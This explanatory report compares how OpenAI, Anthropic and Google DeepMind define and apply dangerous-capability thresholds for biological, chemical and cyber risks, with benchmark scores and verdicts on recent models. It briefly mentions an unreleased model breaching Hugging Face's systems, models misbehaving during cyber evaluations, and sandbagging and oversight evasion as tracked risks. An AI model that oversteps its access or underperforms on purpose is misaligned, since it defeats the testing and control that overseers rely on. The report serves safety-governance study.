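# Comparing AI developers' findings on dangerous capabilities across different risk scales

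## What are the three risk scales, and how does a developer reach a verdict?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, for example by coaching someone through making a biological weapon or by breaking into well-defended computer systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, all run these tests on their strongest models. They publish the results mainly in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests and safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a capable model, such as refusals, misuse filters and security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

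Each company also has a written policy that describes the abilities it watches for, the point at which an ability calls for stronger protection, and what it will do then. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the evaluation group METR, counted twelve developers with such a policy. But each company built its own scale, and the scales differ even in the size of the harm they cover. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers "catastrophic" risk and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples.

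The three developers use different labels to report their results. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Anthropic refers to "ASL-3" protections, and Google DeepMind reports whether a model has reached a "Critical Capability Level". These labels describe different things, so ASL-3 should not be treated as equivalent to High, or OpenAI's Critical as equivalent to Google DeepMind's.

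### What each label describes

A Preparedness level classifies a model's capability. OpenAI assigns one in each of three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. A model is High when it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical when it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. The scale has no grades below High. Because each category is assessed separately, one model can have three different results. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. OpenAI's scale therefore doesn't give a single overall rating of how dangerous Astra is.

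An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a set of technical and operational safeguards. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, also applied the term to models, so a model and its safeguards could share a number. Since October 2024, Anthropic has used ASL only for safeguards and has called the ability that requires them a capability threshold. The ASL-3 safeguards include classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content, access rules for trusted users who need an exemption, security controls, and a continuing search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals.

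A Critical Capability Level, or CCL, is again a description of an ability. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and defines a CCL as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need for one of them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also gives each CCL a lower alert threshold, which is meant to provide a warning before a model reaches the CCL, so a model can pass the threshold without having reached the CCL. Since April 2026, the framework has also included Tracked Capability Levels, which cover lesser, "significant" risks in some domains.

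Comparing "ASL-3" with "High" means comparing how Anthropic guards a model with what OpenAI believes a model can do. If two companies had equally capable models and one raised its protections early, ranking the models by label would make the more cautious company's model look more dangerous. Anthropic also has one capability threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons, and it plans protections at or above ASL-3 for both. Two Claude models on either side of the higher threshold could therefore both have ASL-3 protections. High should instead be compared with an Anthropic capability threshold, and ASL-3 with the safeguards that OpenAI requires once a model is High.

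OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use the word "Critical" differently. OpenAI reserves it for its upper threshold, while Google DeepMind applies it to any ability that, without mitigation, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's usage is generally closer to OpenAI's "High", but whether the thresholds match in a given domain depends on their exact wording.

### From a test to a verdict

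A developer starts with a threat model, an account of who might do what harm with a model's help. OpenAI's High biology threshold concerns a "novice", someone with only a basic technical background, who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. The threshold requires the model's help to be meaningful compared with the tools of 2021. OpenAI hypothesises that one of the novice's main obstacles is a lack of laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, which people learn at the bench and seldom write down.

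The next step is to find tests that track this obstacle. OpenAI relies first on automated tests, which it can repeat for every new model. It adds slower "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful help out of a model) and laboratory studies. Each automated test has an indicative threshold, a score chosen beforehand that OpenAI treats as a sign that a model may have reached the capability threshold.

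Four automated tests bear on whether Astra reaches the High biology threshold. In the virology test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the model reads a laboratory scenario and must pick all the true statements, and no false ones, from a list. ProtocolQA Open-Ended uses commonly published lab protocols with a serious error added to each. The model is told how the experiment came out and must say how to fix the procedure. The tacit knowledge test consists of multiple-choice questions about details that are obscure to anyone who has not worked in the field or tried the protocol. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out procedures they had used themselves, changed any that came from publications, and added subtle mistakes.

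| Test | Questions | Basis of the indicative threshold | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | About the 80th percentile of 36 virology experts | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | Experts' consensus answers | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
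| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 80th percentile of 12 PhD experts | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counts three of the four as above the mark, but only two are above it on the plain scores. The difference is the tacit knowledge test, where Astra refused many questions. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some of this material, so a low score may reflect refusals more than a lack of knowledge. The company therefore counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper bound. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers out of 60, plus 16 refusals. If Astra had done as well on the refused questions as on the other 44, it would have scored about 86%, still above the mark. The adjustment is generous, but Astra would probably have passed if it had answered every question.

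A bigger weakness is that OpenAI suspects two of the three passed tests, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, of being saturated or close to it. Models now do so well on them that the scores are of little use for telling models apart, and OpenAI is considering retiring both tests. The one miss came on well-known published protocols, where one might have expected a language model to be strongest.

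The four tests also measure something different from the threshold, which concerns how much a novice gains. They compare a model's written answers with those of trained scientists, and no novice takes part or handles anything in a laboratory. None of them covers chemistry, since OpenAI uses the biological tests as indicators for the whole category. The scores can therefore support a verdict only by inference.

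At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of company leaders, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its members receive a Capabilities Report with the scores and anything that should affect how they interpret them. They can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. The framework calls for "holistic judgment" on all the evidence rather than a formula, such as a majority of tests passed. The group concluded that OpenAI should treat Astra as High as a precaution, and OpenAI adds that further laboratory studies may change this. OpenAI ran four other tests for the Critical biology threshold, on tasks such as predicting how mutations alter a protein. Astra scored below the mark on all four, but the marks are preliminary, and OpenAI describes three of them as difficult to set.

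Anthropic's verdicts depend less strictly on scores. Its 2023 policy used tests specified in advance. Since October 2024, Anthropic has asked its staff to make an affirmative case, at first that a model was far enough from a threshold and now, more broadly, that the risk is acceptable. The current policy does not list the evaluations that will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, because Anthropic thinks it is too early to be that specific. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but conceded that the assessments needed to rule this out were "more subjective than we would like".

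Google DeepMind's approach is somewhere between the two. Its alert thresholds may rest on expert assessments and other information as well as test results. When a model reaches one, staff examine how close it is to the CCL and draw up a response plan. If they conclude that the CCL is still distant, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. An alert is therefore a reason to investigate further, and two alerts a year apart may not represent the same level of ability.

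OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind then each reach the verdict on their own models. At OpenAI, an advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a Risk Report. Anthropic issues this report every three to six months, and it is broader than a system card, covering all the company's publicly deployed models and some internal ones. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the report after it is approved. Google DeepMind's own governance bodies make what it calls a risk acceptance determination. Outsiders may test, comment or advise, and in some cases Anthropic must commission a public external review.

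The last step is to assess the safeguards and decide whether to release the model. A developer can release a model even after a Critical verdict, as OpenAI did with Astra, which reached that level in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It tightened the model's isolation and monitoring, delayed parts of its development and gathered more evidence. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold, but that the new safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released Astra two days later, with the most advanced cyber abilities open only to a limited group.

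The strength of a model's safeguards is a poor guide to its capabilities, because developers can also consider other companies' models when deciding how much protection is needed. Google DeepMind may take into account what other public models can already do, on the reasoning that one more similar model adds little risk. OpenAI may make a similar adjustment if a rival releases a High or Critical model without similar safeguards, subject to conditions that include a public acknowledgement. At Anthropic, the board and the trust must explicitly approve such an argument whenever it plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

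### Versions from 2023 to December 2026

Anthropic published the first of the three policies on 19 September 2023. OpenAI published a beta version of its policy on 18 December 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its policy on 17 May 2024. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists the policy's domains as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research.

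Anthropic has changed its scale the most. Version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, separated capability thresholds from ASLs. In version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the next ASL's tests in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to alone. Anthropic also stopped defining future ASLs, because fixed lists of controls for models that do not yet exist had proved "overly rigid", and now uses the term only for protections already in place. Future models therefore have no defined ASL-4 or ASL-5 to reach. Four smaller revisions followed, up to version 3.4 of 8 July 2026, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December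 2026.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 15 April 2025. It removed the levels "low" and "medium", which according to OpenAI had played no operational part in its work, so a "medium" in an older system card now corresponds only to "below High". OpenAI also wrote there that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level first. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. (Another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.) The April 2025 text remains the latest known version, and OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom shows no newer one among its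 items from 7 October to 9 November 2026. A separate Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) issued in May to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, leaves the Preparedness Framework in place as the foundation.

Google DeepMind's applicable text is version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. Version 2.0, dated 4 February 2025, added an approach to deceptive alignment, the danger that a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of its CCLs in version 3.0, in September 2025. Version 3.1 introduced the Tracked Capability Levels. It also raised the security standard for misuse risks, according to an outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

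### Which domains each scale covers

All three scales cover biological and chemical weapons and automated AI research, but not all of them cover the other risks. The most striking gap is in cybersecurity. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for it, so Anthropic's scale has no equivalent to Astra's Critical rating, OpenAI's most severe verdict so far. Anthropic's models may still have dangerous cyber capabilities, but there is no formal verdict to compare.

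Google DeepMind and OpenAI disagree about whether manipulation belongs on a risk scale. Google DeepMind has a CCL for harmful manipulation, meaning the misuse of a model's persuasive powers in ways that could lead to large-scale harm. OpenAI had a similar category, persuasion, but dropped it in April 2025, arguing that the problem needs society-wide solutions and does not fit its criteria for severe harm. It now deals with political manipulation through its usage rules.

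OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of its tracked categories, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. They are now a "Research Category", which OpenAI studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. Several abilities related to loss of control are also Research Categories, including autonomous replication (a model copying itself and acquiring resources without help) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests). Anthropic has a threshold for automated research that covers AI and other fields, such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now it tests only AI research.

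| Domain | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical | Two thresholds: non-novel and novel weapons | CCL and Tracked Capability Level, within a wider domain that includes nuclear and radiological threats |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category, no level | No threshold | Part of the same domain as biological and chemical weapons |
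| Cyberattacks | High and Critical | No threshold | CCL |
| Automated AI research | High and Critical, as "AI self-improvement" | One threshold, which also extends to other key fields of research | CCLs |
| Misaligned behaviour and evasion of oversight | Research Categories, no level | Threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness |
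| Autonomous replication | Research Category, no level | No threshold; a checkpoint replaced the original one in 2024 | No separate domain; "autonomy" was one in 2024 |
| Persuasion and manipulation | No category since April 2025 | No threshold | CCL for harmful manipulation |

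## Do the biological and chemical thresholds describe the same capability?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower thresholds for biological and chemical weapons both concern help for people with little training. They are nearly equivalent, so a model that reaches one is probably at or close to the other. The two companies' upper thresholds mainly concern new kinds of weapon and overlap only partly. Google DeepMind has no separate upper threshold. Its one CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons does not distinguish between known and new weapons, so it is closest to the other companies' lower thresholds.

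### Help for people with little training

OpenAI's High threshold covers models that can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons, called CB-1 in its system cards, covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. The table uses Google DeepMind's September 2025 rewording of its CCL.

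| | OpenAI: High | Anthropic: non-novel weapons (CB-1) | Google DeepMind: CBRN uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What they do with it | Create known biological or chemical threats | Make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, and deploy them | Cause harm in a set of reference scenarios |
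| How much help | Meaningful, and enough to enable the novice | Significant | Enough to add to the expected harm |
| Compared with what | The tools of 2021 | Online resources of 2023 in the 2025 policy; no date in the current wording | No date in the definition |
| How severe the harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Severe |

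The baseline year affects how easily a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI's baseline of 2021 predates ChatGPT, so a model could count as High even if it were no more helpful than existing free chatbots. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic compared full access to a model with the online resources available in 2023, assuming attackers who had funding and up to a year but no specialist expertise at the start. Other things being equal, OpenAI's earlier date makes High slightly easier to reach. Both comparisons are difficult to run, and Anthropic conceded that its own was "hard to make in practice".

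OpenAI's threshold covers only creating the threat, while Anthropic's also covers deploying it. Anthropic's 2025 policy was inconsistent. Its summary referred to people who "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, but its detailed definition referred to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. With "or", strong help at a single stage would be enough to meet the threshold. The current policy uses only the "and" wording, which is harder to meet.

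Anthropic also narrowed the threshold in other ways when it rewrote the policy in 2026. The 2025 version, called CBRN-3, included radiological and nuclear weapons and set no minimum for the damage. The current version, CB-1, covers only chemical and biological weapons with the potential for catastrophe. A CBRN-3 finding from 2025 and a CB-1 finding from 2026 therefore refer to slightly different capabilities, even though both led to ASL-3 protections. The catastrophe condition may also make Anthropic's threshold differ from OpenAI's, because a chemical attack that killed several thousand people would count as severe harm for OpenAI but might not be a catastrophe in Anthropic's sense.

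These differences matter mainly for borderline models, because both companies worry that more people will be able to carry out an attack. OpenAI describes the risk at its High threshold as more likely and more frequent terrorism by non-state actors using known agents. In May 2025, Anthropic described its CBRN-3 threat model as many people gaining access to an unguarded model, more likely through a universal jailbreak than theft of the weights.

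Google DeepMind's CCL is harder to match with either of them because it classifies attackers by resources rather than training. A skilled biologist with little money falls within it but is not one of OpenAI's novices. The wording has also changed. The February 2025 version required the model to help low-resourced actors significantly with dual-use scientific protocols (laboratory methods with both peaceful and harmful uses), in a way that substantially increased their ability to cause a mass casualty event. The September version added medium-resourced actors and replaced the mass casualty event with additional expected harm. Expected harm combines the size of an attack with its probability, so a small rise in the chance of a very large attack could be enough to meet the threshold. How much help a novice would need from the model depends on the reference scenarios.

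### Novel weapons

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control's most dangerous class. It also reaches the threshold if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

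Since the revision of May 2026, a model crosses Anthropic's upper threshold, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes. With the model, this team could design, test and deploy an agent without recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and the weapon must be able to cause consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

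Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy used a different threshold, CBRN-4, which concerned moderately resourced state programmes. A model would reach it by raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. The 2026 wording seems easier to meet in that the model has to replace one scarce specialist rather than create the equivalent of a whole elite programme, but harder in that it requires success from design through to deployment. Anthropic said it made the May revision to "better track the threat model of concern".

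A model that crossed CB-2 with a biological weapon would probably also be Critical for OpenAI, because it would have enabled a trained team to develop a novel threat. The reverse is less likely. A model might help a leading virologist develop something new by supplying the one skill they lack, yet be unable to replace the virologist. OpenAI's automation route has no counterpart in Anthropic's policy. If a model could, on its own, run a laboratory that synthesised a known, regulated pathogen, OpenAI would have to call it Critical, but CB-2 would not apply because the weapon would not be novel.

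The two verdicts also have different consequences. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. For a model that crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its protections to a wider range of uses and to recommend policies for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

### Three verdicts in the summer of 2025

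Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model that came close enough to a biology threshold for the company to respond. The companies' verdicts are a natural experiment in how the three scales treat similar evidence, though only a rough one because the models and most of the tests were different.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. Its *System card* (2025) covers uplift trials, expert red-teaming, virology tasks and several sets of biology questions. In the main uplift trial, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards. The plans scored 25% on average without the model and 63% with it, an uplift of about 2.5 times. Anthropic could not rule out that the model provided ASL-3 levels of uplift, so it released the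 model with ASL-3 protections. Its policy at the time required it to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

The trial is more direct evidence of uplift than a question-and-answer test, because it measures how much better people do with the model. But it measured the quality of written plans, and a person with a good plan may still fail in the laboratory. The margins of error were also wide, at about ±13 percentage points for both groups. The result supports the claim that Opus 4 helped with planning, but it doesn't establish that a novice could have produced a weapon.

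OpenAI predicted a High rating before it had the model to test. In June, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told Axios that the company expected some successors to its o3 model to reach High, according to Fortune (2025). On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can use a web browser and a computer terminal. In the system card, OpenAI "decided to treat this launch as High capability" while stating that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help novices. It used the same wording for GPT-5 in August. In a copy kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company documents, that wording is followed by "we have chosen to take a precautionary approach".

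Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August and reported that the model had enough technical knowledge in some CBRN scenarios to reach the alert threshold. It continued its assessment and added safeguards as a precaution, but did not declare that the model had reached the CCL itself.

All three companies found that their model had substantial knowledge but could not be sure how much it would help an attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI treated their models as if they had crossed the lower threshold. Google DeepMind could report a warning without reporting a crossing, because only its scale has an alert threshold. These verdicts don't show that Deep Think was less dangerous than Opus 4 or ChatGPT Agent.

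It is also unclear whether the companies would have reached the same verdict from the same evidence. Anthropic had data showing a measured difference between two groups of people, while Google DeepMind based its finding on what the model knew. None of the companies published results from running its main test on another company's model. The three companies were similarly uncertain at about the same time, but this does not show that their models were equally capable.

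### The lower threshold in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the lower threshold no longer separated the leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in biology and chemistry, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. In September, OpenAI also designated GPT-6 Astra as High as a precaution. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It was less concerned about the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, which it thought would provide limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, though it was uncertain how much.

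Anthropic's statements about its strongest models have not become more definite as the models have improved. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which was released to a limited group in April 2026, the threshold was "likely crossed" and the remaining catastrophic risk was "very low but not negligible". For the later and more capable Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, and that it "conservatively" treats this one as having passed. Yet it now describes the remaining risk as "low" rather than "very low".

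Anthropic's reason for not settling the question is that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the protections for that threshold are in place. This makes sense for deciding how to guard a model, but it makes the verdict less useful for comparison. "Treated as CB-1" and "treated as High" now mean that both companies apply strong biological safeguards, but indicate little about how far beyond the threshold a model might be.

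### The upper threshold in 2026

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has declared that a model crossed its upper biology threshold, but they based their conclusions on different kinds of evidence. OpenAI relied mainly on its four automated tests for its Critical threshold. All four are prediction tasks, and three use unpublished laboratory data. OpenAI also ran a helpful-only version of Astra, which was trained not to refuse requests. The table gives the better of the available scores.

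| What the model predicts | Measure | Indicative threshold for Critical | Best Astra score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether altered shells of a gene-therapy virus will assemble | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | Share of variation explained | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
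| Which mutations will arise in viruses that infect bacteria | Prediction error (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra came closest on the gene-therapy virus, but it did no better there than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529. The results are consistent with a model well short of expert-level biological design, but they are weaker evidence about the Critical threshold as a whole. OpenAI and the outside experts it consulted identified five bottlenecks to reaching that threshold: creative ideation, novel design, laboratory assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. OpenAI classes all four tasks as tests of novel design. None directly tests the automation route, in which a model completes the work without human intervention.

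OpenAI also published final results for two older tests it was retiring. Astra scored lower than Sol on both, with 0% against 7.6% on a protein-binding task and 11.27% against 13.7% on a DNA design task. Astra is generally the more capable model, so its lower scores are a reason to be cautious about low scores on narrow design tasks.

Outside testers found that Astra outperformed Sol on broader work. SecureBio asked Astra's helpful-only version to reproduce published biological AI models on its own, and it reached 83% of their published performance, compared with 69% for Sol, according to OpenAI. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* had already described Sol as highly capable on every biology benchmark SecureBio used. Astra was also the first model in SecureBio's tests to produce usable protein designs within the limits on time and computing power. Both Astra results involve longer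 and more independent work than the four prediction tasks, but neither shows that the model could enable an expert to develop a novel weapon.

Anthropic relies more on people. For Mythos 5.1, it asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and then rate the model's help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means it is comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists gave it a 3, and a third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4. Since CB-2 is about replacing world-leading specialists, this rating is closer to the wording of the threshold than any of OpenAI's four tasks, though it rests on the opinions of a small panel.

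A second exercise gave a less reassuring result. Five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

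Anthropic agrees with the exercise's organisers that generalists largely overcame the expertise gap in this scenario. If so, the model can already substitute for some specialist knowledge, at least in planning. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. The two findings are compatible, because matching an ordinary specialist in a planning exercise is much easier than replacing one of the world's few hundred leading experts through to deployment. But Anthropic's conclusion depends heavily on that distinction, and the crop exercise had only five teams.

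Anthropic has acknowledged that the margin is shrinking. When it judged that the earlier Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also believed that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This comes close to OpenAI's criterion of enabling an expert, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would have rated Mythos 5 Critical, since significant uplift may not extend to creating a novel pathogen. Still, OpenAI could plausibly have found the same evidence harder to dismiss under its wording than Anthropic did under its own.

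Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. It is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as having strong biology safeguards for general use. One model can therefore reach the public in two forms with the same capability verdict but very different practical risks. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the system card's findings from another 16-hour exercise, which had one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

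Anthropic again decided that the model did not cross CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards in detail, agreed but objected that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed the decision. The objection is strong. A rise from 8.4 to 15 days is a large improvement in one measure, but without a cutoff set beforehand, readers can't tell whether 30 days would cross the threshold.

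### Evidence that would settle the doubtful cases

For the lower thresholds, the missing evidence is a controlled laboratory study with novices. Researchers would randomly assign people with basic training to work with or without a model, then compare how well they performed tasks that use harmless materials but require similar skills. To compare developers, researchers would need helpful-only versions of each company's model and a common control group. A study whose control group used today's chatbots would measure what the newest model adds, but OpenAI's definition requires a comparison with what was available in 2021.

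For CB-2, the most useful study would be a larger version of the specialist exercise, with world-leading experts in the comparison group and outcomes that researchers could check by experiment. If blinded graders could not distinguish teams of recent PhDs from those experts, and the teams' designs worked equally well, Anthropic's case that the threshold has not been crossed would be much weaker. The same study would inform OpenAI's criterion about experts if it included an arm in which the world-leading experts also used the model. OpenAI's automation criterion needs a separate test, in which a model runs a complete laboratory process on a harmless organism without human help.

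Google DeepMind's CCL requires a different kind of evidence. Whether it sits above or below High and CB-1 depends on who the attackers are in its reference scenarios, how much help they start with, and how much additional expected harm counts as severe. An outside group with those details could apply the CCL to the same novice study and see whether Google DeepMind's verdict would match the other developers'.

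## Do the cybersecurity thresholds describe the same capability?

The cybersecurity thresholds describe different capabilities. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, Google DeepMind has one, and Anthropic's policy has none. Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to High than to Critical, but it depends on how much harm a model adds, while OpenAI's thresholds depend on what the model can do largely by itself. A model that OpenAI rates Critical would almost certainly reach Google DeepMind's threshold too, but one rated High might not.

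### What the definitions require

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyber operations. It can do this either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that are useful in real attacks.

Critical also has two routes. For the exploit route, a model must be able to develop zero-day exploits (working attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". "Hardened" systems have added defences that make them difficult to attack. For the attack route, the model must be able to devise and carry out a complete and novel attack strategy against hardened targets, given only a general goal.

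Google DeepMind's threshold, cyber uplift level 1, is much less specific. In the September 2025 wording, a model reaches it if it helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale.

| | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Google DeepMind: cyber uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Automates whole operations, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities | Develops zero-day exploits, or devises and executes novel attacks | Helps with high-impact attacks |
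| Targets | Reasonably hardened, for whole operations | Hardened | Not specified |
| Human role | Small, since the model automates the work | None for exploits; a general goal for attacks | A person may do much of the work |
| What counts as enough | Bottlenecks to larger operations disappear | The model succeeds | Severe additional expected harm |

Suppose a model could run ransomware attacks from start to finish against ordinary companies with decent defences. OpenAI would have to rate it High. It would not be Critical, because the targets are not hardened enough and the methods are familiar. Google DeepMind would need to estimate how many more attacks would happen and how much damage they would do. If defenders stopped most of them, the model could meet OpenAI's High threshold but not Google DeepMind's threshold.

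Conversely, a model might help a skilled criminal group enough to make a very damaging attack noticeably more likely, yet be unable to finish any operation alone. That model could meet Google DeepMind's threshold, while OpenAI might still consider it below High.

Google DeepMind's previous wording, from February 2025, was easier to compare with OpenAI's. It required the model to help significantly with high-impact attacks and to cut their overall cost or resources at least tenfold. OpenAI's phrase about removing bottlenecks suggests roughly the same saving. The September version has no such figure, so the result now depends more on Google DeepMind's estimates of harm.

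### How Anthropic handles cyber capability without a threshold

The table of thresholds in Anthropic's policy lists four threats, and cyberattacks are not among them. Anthropic must cover those four in its Risk Reports and can add others, but the policy doesn't require it to decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of cyber capability.

Anthropic tests cyber capabilities extensively, but its *System card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports these evaluations separately from those the policy requires. Mowshowitz's review of the Mythos 5.2 card follows the same division. The results are mostly comparisons with Anthropic's other models. Mythos 5.1, for example, has the "strongest overall cyber capabilities" of any model the company had released, and it matches or exceeds Mythos 5. These comparisons show that the newest model is better at hacking than the last one, but not whether either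 has reached a threshold.

Anthropic's policy leaves legal requirements that go beyond it to separate compliance frameworks. The Mythos 5.1 card mentions one of these, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025 to comply with California law. That framework covers offensive cyber capability, so Anthropic has a formal process for this risk. But the executive summaries of the system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 give no cyber level under either the policy or the framework.

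Cyber behaviour can also affect the formal assessment indirectly. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the company was less certain after recent disclosures of incidents in which models had behaved badly during cybersecurity evaluations. This estimate concerns what a model might do of its own accord rather than how much it would help a criminal.

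Rather than use a threshold, Anthropic adjusts its restrictions for each model. Its cyber safeguards, like its biological ones, are stricter on Fable than on Mythos, which it reserves for vetted users. Fable 5.1 blocks many requests that could help either attackers or defenders, but any user may ask it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model's cyber abilities had grown, and it accepted that its filters would block some harmless work.

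These restrictions are similar to OpenAI's limits on access to Astra. The clearest practical difference is that, before release, OpenAI's framework required safeguards even for internal use of Astra because of its cyber capabilities, whereas Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold that could trigger such a requirement.

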